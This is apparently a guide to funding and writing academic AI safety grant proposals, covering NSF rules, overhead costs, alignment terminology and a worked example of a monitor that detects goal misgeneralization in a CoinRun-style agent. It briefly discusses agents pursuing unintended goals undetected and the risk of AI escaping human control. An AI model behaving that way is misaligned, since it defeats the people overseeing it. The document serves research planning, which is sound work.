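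Some comparable calls have also closed. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, due May 17, offered either up to $1 million or $1 million to more than $5 million for projects of one to three years. Applications were due October 31 for Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which favors people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. The Long-Term Future Fund and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project have funded alignment research before, and applicants can check their sites for current calls.

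Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure runs for several funders, is accepting applications. Its first round has already been decided. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, organizations and individuals from most countries can apply, and the application has only four required sections. Evaluators and funders then recommend how much each project should get. The funders commit no money in advance, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, so applicants can't tell at the start how much will be available.

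Researchers who mainly need computing can also look to companies. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits on its Tinker platform for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits do not pay salaries, but researchers could use them to get the preliminary results that make a larger proposal credible.

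### How overhead changes the budget

Two grants of the same size can pay for very different amounts of research, depending on overhead. If a university charges overhead at rate *r* on all direct costs, a total award *T* leaves *T*/(1 + *r*) for the project. At an illustrative rate of 55 percent, a $750,000 award leaves about $484,000 for research and $266,000 for overhead. The rate is realistic, since the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign charges 58.6 percent, according to FYI, a science policy news service.

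Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' indirect costs to 10 percent of direct costs. At that rate, the same $750,000 leaves about $682,000 for research, $198,000 (41 percent) more than in the NSF example. The foundation could fund the research in that example for about $532,000.

The real gap is usually smaller because universities normally exempt some costs, such as equipment and graduate tuition, from federal overhead. If $80,000 of the NSF budget were exempt tuition, about $512,000 would be left for research instead of $484,000. Applicants should get the correct figures from their university's research office before deciding how much work to promise.

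A low cap on indirect costs can also conflict with the university's own rules. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* sets a minimum of 15 percent on foundation awards to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school. If a funder pays less, the researcher has to recover the difference another way, such as by charging faculty salary directly to the grant. With $682,000 of direct costs and a 10 percent cap, the shortfall would be about $34,000. Some universities waive overhead on gifts, and Coefficient Giving was willing to consider paying grants as gifts.

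### Matching the applicant to the route

Future CoRe suits a professor who wants to support a doctoral student for several years on a question of general scientific interest and can tolerate a long wait. It is also the better federal option for a PI who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. AI Forge suits an established group with an eligible PI, a project that fits a published challenge and a university willing to submit it as its only entry. A foundation suits someone whose case for funding depends on a specific catastrophic risk, who needs money quickly or who lacks a university's backing. For now, though, any of these applicants may have to wait for a suitable call.

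Applying to two funders makes sense when each would pay for a different part of the work. In the rare-misbehavior project, a philanthropic grant or company credits could cover a six-month pilot on current language models, while Future CoRe supports the longer theoretical work. The pilot might be finished before NSF decides on the proposal. A group could also propose a one-year demonstration to AI Forge and the underlying science to Future CoRe.

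Sending the same project to two funders in the hope that one accepts it makes less sense. NSF requires applicants to disclose their other current and pending support, and will not knowingly pay for work that another grant already covers. An applicant who submits the same project twice anyway should decide in advance what to drop or change if both funders accept it. Given NSF's current odds and delays, a PI who has students to pay should probably still have a second application under way, even if NSF is the best fit.

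## Writing the proposal for academic reviewers

### Who reads it

A safety proposal sent to NSF today will probably have fewer readers than it would have had under SLES. Since December 8, 2025, NSF has required two reviews of a full proposal instead of three, and its own staff can supply some of them, though NSF has been inconsistent about how many. The text of the rule in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) sets no limit on staff reviews, but the summary above it allows only one. A memo to staff from a week earlier, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), allows one staff review to replace an outside one only in rare cases, when a search has failed to find two outside reviewers. Applicants will probably have two outside readers but may have only one.

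In the same memo, NSF encouraged program officers to decline low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion and said they would soon be able to recommend strong proposals without one too. Panelists would lose the right to call for a discussion in either case. Most panel summaries should be three to five sentences long. NSF also discourages program officers from requiring applicants to respond to their reviews before an award.

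NSF attributed the changes to its smaller workforce and the backlog from a 43-day shutdown. Cobb (2026) reported in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* that staffing was at 65 percent of its February 2025 level and that NSF struggles to find reviewers for rapidly developing technologies. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that some critics think the agency may now be worse at selecting the best proposals.

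On a panel, a specialist can explain an unfamiliar problem to the other reviewers. If a program officer decides from two written reviews, there is no such discussion, and the applicant may get no chance to correct a misunderstanding. The proposal therefore has to explain the problem early. *Advice on writing an NSF CAREER proposal*, from a computer science lab at George Mason University, warns that reviewers come from the applicant's field but not the subfield, so they don't start out convinced that the problem matters. It recommends stating the harm from leaving the problem unsolved "in blood and money". Page one should name the system, what goes wrong with it, who is harmed and what the project would change.

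Before drafting, the PI should write to the program officer, who picks the reviewers and may write one of the reviews. One page is enough to cover the question, the method, the expected result and the program the project seems to fit. The PI can also ask about an EAGER grant and whether the program accepts suggestions for reviewers, as NSF did for SLES. EAGER grants last up to two years, and NSF has raised their ceiling from $300,000 to $400,000, including indirect costs.

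The rules may change again, so applicants should reread them shortly before they submit. Stone announced trials of "Golden Tickets", which would let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF has dropped, for now, a plan to align its grantmaking with a May proposal from the White House budget office.

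### Four headings for a first draft

SLES applicants had to include sections called Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation, and NSF returned proposals that lacked any of them. These sections are still a good template for a safety proposal to another program, as long as the applicant also follows that program's format. It makes sense to draft them in this order because each depends on the one before.

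Components describes the parts of the system and explains why they are suitable, including why the system needs machine learning. A weak version proposes to study "AI agents" without specifying the model, the tools it can use or what it controls. Another describes a task that a few hand-written rules could handle.

The Rationale section contains the safety specification in plain language, with its error bound, and explains why the system needs it. NSF wanted an end-to-end specification, one that covers the whole system. A proposal can fail by bounding the error of a car's image classifier without showing how a misread image affects the car's braking. More often, it fails because its specification consists of adjectives such as "trustworthy" and "aligned" that no experiment could contradict.

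The Safety Plan states the assumptions about the environment and the technique for measuring how fully the system meets the specification. NSF accepted automated, semi-automated and interactive techniques. If a graduate student will read transcripts and flag worrying ones, reviewers will ask whether a second student would flag the same ones. A plan can also assume so much about the environment that no real deployment would satisfy its assumptions.

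In the validation plan, the team explains how it will check that the technique works, both in simulation and on a real system. The usual mistake is to test the technique under the same conditions the team used to develop it. In a good plan, the team also states which result would count against the technique.

NSF now requires grantees to share all data behind a publication when it appears, so a team that expects to collect dangerous material, such as working attacks, has to use its data management plan to justify withholding it. Another recent rule bars teams that test on drones from using NSF money to buy aircraft from certain foreign manufacturers.

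### Intellectual merit and broader impacts

To have intellectual merit, a safety project has to produce knowledge that remains useful after the system it studies is out of date. For example, a proposal to find out which features of the training data predict the objective an agent learns would give other researchers something they could use, whereas a proposal to make one agent commit fewer dangerous mistakes would only improve that agent.

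Intellectual merit probably counts for more than broader impacts in practice, although NSF tells reviewers to give both full consideration. In a survey of about 200 NSF staff, 61 percent said they put more weight on intellectual merit, and about a third weighted the two equally, according to the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026). The survey also found that 96 percent thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half thought so for broader impacts. The board, which oversees NSF, wants to rename broader impacts "Societal Benefits".

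Safety researchers can easily become complacent about broader impacts because the research itself seems like the benefit. "Safe AI will benefit everyone" gives a reviewer nothing to assess. A promise to release a test suite in year two, with a letter from a robotics lab that intends to use it, is much easier to believe. The plan doesn't have to include a product, since Stone says NSF's discovery-focused programs will not require applicants to address later-stage development.

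Successful proposals from 2023 are a risky model for this part. The SLES solicitation listed the participation of underrepresented groups among the outcomes NSF valued, and McKenzie notes that the statutory criterion includes diversity objectives. But FYI reported that NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have since terminated thousands of grants, citing misalignment with agency priorities. Applicants should ask their research office what is now safe to include.

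### Translating alignment terms

Some alignment terms need translating for a review panel. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The table pairs these and two other terms with ones reviewers are likely to know.

| Alignment term | Term for the panel | Subfield and literature | What the translation loses |
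|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Distribution shift | Machine learning: domain generalization, shortcut learning, transfer in reinforcement learning | The agent stays competent, whereas distribution shift usually suggests falling accuracy |
| Catastrophic risk | Tail risk | Statistics and control: extreme-value theory, rare-event simulation, risk-sensitive control | The harm may be irreversible and unprecedented, and it need not be rare |
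| Mechanistic interpretability | Inspection of a model's internal logic | Explainable AI and software engineering: feature attribution, program analysis | The aim of recovering the actual computation, not just a plausible account of one decision |
| Scalable oversight | Human-AI interaction | Human-computer interaction: trust in automation, decision support, quality control in crowdsourcing | The supervisor may be less able than the system, which may be misleading them |

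The choice of term also affects who reviews the proposal and what they expect. A program officer who sees "human-AI interaction" may pick reviewers who want a user study with enough participants. Reviewers who work on distribution shift will expect comparisons with existing methods on standard benchmarks.

"Tail risk" is the least faithful of the four translations. Statisticians estimate a tail from data on less extreme events, but researchers have no record of smaller AI takeovers to extrapolate from. The best remedy is to use the familiar term and then state what it leaves out. For goal misgeneralization, NSF's phrase "competently achieving unintended objectives" already does this.

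### Whether to name catastrophic risk

The first reason to name loss of control in the proposal is honesty. If the PI chose the project because advanced AI might escape human control, reviewers can't fully judge the design without knowing that. For example, they may wonder why a team is testing for concealed failures when ordinary ones are more common. The subject is also less unusual than it was in 2023. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently questioned whether humanity could keep control of vastly more capable systems.

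The case for leaving human extinction out of the proposal rests mostly on how reviewers make decisions. With only two reviews, one reviewer who finds the scenario far-fetched could get the proposal rejected. Reviewers also compare the plan with the promised benefit, and three years of work on simulated agents looks small compared with the survival of humanity. Most good safety projects have a nearer-term benefit that is real and much easier to defend.

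A sensible compromise is to make the main case without catastrophic risk and mention it in a sentence or two, where it explains a design choice or the long-term benefit. If there would be no reason to fund the project without those sentences, a foundation is probably a better funder. Hiding the risk when the project depends on it to make sense will make the design look arbitrary.

### "Super intelligence" in official documents

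On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers everything US law already defines as artificial intelligence, including a simple spam filter. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order leaves existing grants unchanged, and it expects new solicitations to use the term.

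The order addresses agencies, not applicants. NSF's *Super Intelligence* says the agency is updating its own communications. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a definition but no instructions for applicants. Trump has described people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy", but Giella found both terms in use at federal agencies. Six of the 12 projects in one Energy Department award announcement had "AI" in their names.

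The definition may change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

Applicants should use the official term wherever a solicitation prescribes it, such as in a title or program name. Elsewhere, "machine learning system" or "trained agent" is usually clearer. This matters particularly in alignment research, where "superintelligence" already means a system far more capable than people. Anyone searching for calls should try both the official term and "artificial intelligence", since the "Find funding in SI" link on NSF's page searches for the latter.

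### From forum pitch to panel text

Suppose a researcher wants to predict when a trained agent will pursue an unintended goal in new conditions. On an AI safety forum, the pitch might read:

> Advanced agents may learn goals that only correlate with what we reward. In deployment they could pursue those goals competently, and we might not notice until it's too late. We want to predict when this will happen.

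Forum readers will know the background, but a panel can't tell from this which system the team will study or what counts as success. The applicant could start from an experiment with the video game CoinRun that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles on the way. A version for the panel might read:

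> *Components.* We study an agent that learns to collect an object in simulated levels, and a monitor that reads the agent's internal activity at the start of each level. The monitor predicts whether the agent will pursue the object or something that merely accompanied it in training, and stops the episode if it predicts the latter. The agent has to learn because we cannot write rules for every level. *Rationale.* An episode is bad if the agent finishes the level but leaves the object behind. Crash detectors miss this failure because the agent appears to be working normally. At most 0.1 percent of the episodes that the monitor allows may be bad, with 95 percent confidence. The monitor must allow at least 80 percent of all episodes, so it cannot succeed by stopping everything. *Safety Plan.* The 0.1 percent bound applies to levels from a published generator that varies the layout, the obstacles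 and the object's position. A script scores every episode. *Validation.* We will fix the agent and monitor, then draw a new level for each episode until the monitor has allowed 2,995. The system does not pass if any of these episodes is bad. We will also run 200 trials on a small wheeled robot, and test levels with features that the generator never produces. For those levels we will report error rates but claim no bound.

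The figure of 2,995 comes from the formula for clean tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with *p* at 0.1 percent. The team needs the result to be at most 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

A system that violates the specification would therefore pass at most one time in 20. If the monitor allows 80 percent of episodes, the team needs to run about 3,750 in total. If all 200 robot trials are clean, they support a bound of only about 1.5 percent.

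A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. One with a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a system would need a true rate of about one in 28,000. The team could plan a longer test of about 4,740 episodes that allows one bad episode, but it has to choose that test before seeing any results. If it extends the test only after a failure, the 95 percent figure no longer holds.

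The episodes must also be independent. If a deterministic agent plays the same 30 levels 100 times each, the team has 3,000 episodes but only 30 independent tests, enough for a bound of about 10 percent.

None of this applies to conditions outside the tested set. The 0.1 percent is an average over levels from the generator. If the generator never produces a level with two objects, the team will get the same clean record whether the agent handles such levels perfectly or fails every time, however many episodes it runs from that generator.

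If no condition is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the team can claim that the rate of bad episodes in use is at most ten times the tested rate, or 1 percent here. This bound doesn't cover conditions that never appeared in the test. Any claim about those has to rest on a theory of how the agent generalizes, and developing that theory is the project's intellectual merit.

### Faults that sink safety proposals

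A draft without a measurable outcome tends to be full of verbs like "explore" and "investigate". Its timeline lists activities, such as building a dataset in year one, but no result the team could use to judge whether the idea worked. A colleague who reads a draft should be able to say what result would count as failure. If they can't, the specification is missing or too vague.

A reviewer who has spent 20 years on runtime monitoring will notice if a proposal neglects academic work and cites almost nothing but forum posts and company reports. George Mason University advises applicants entering a new area to assume that the people already working in it will review the proposal. Applicants should explain what those researchers have tried and why it doesn't solve the problem the proposal addresses. Applicants who use a chatbot for the literature review should check every reference, since NSF's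 definition of research misconduct now explicitly covers fabrication and plagiarism committed with AI tools in a proposal.

Some drafts claim guarantees that the method can't provide, using "ensure" or "provably safe" on page one when the validation section contains only a benchmark. The PI can search for these words and match each to a theorem or test and its assumptions. In the CoinRun example, "The monitor will prevent goal misgeneralization" would have to be narrowed to a claim about levels from the generator.

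When safety is only a label, the word appears in the proposal's title and broader impacts section but not in its experiments. The team measures accuracy or average reward, and would run the same experiments even if nobody cared about safety. SLES excluded such projects, and critics suspected that academics would submit them anyway. Fixing such a proposal requires adding an experiment in which a system can score well on the usual measures and still fail on safety.
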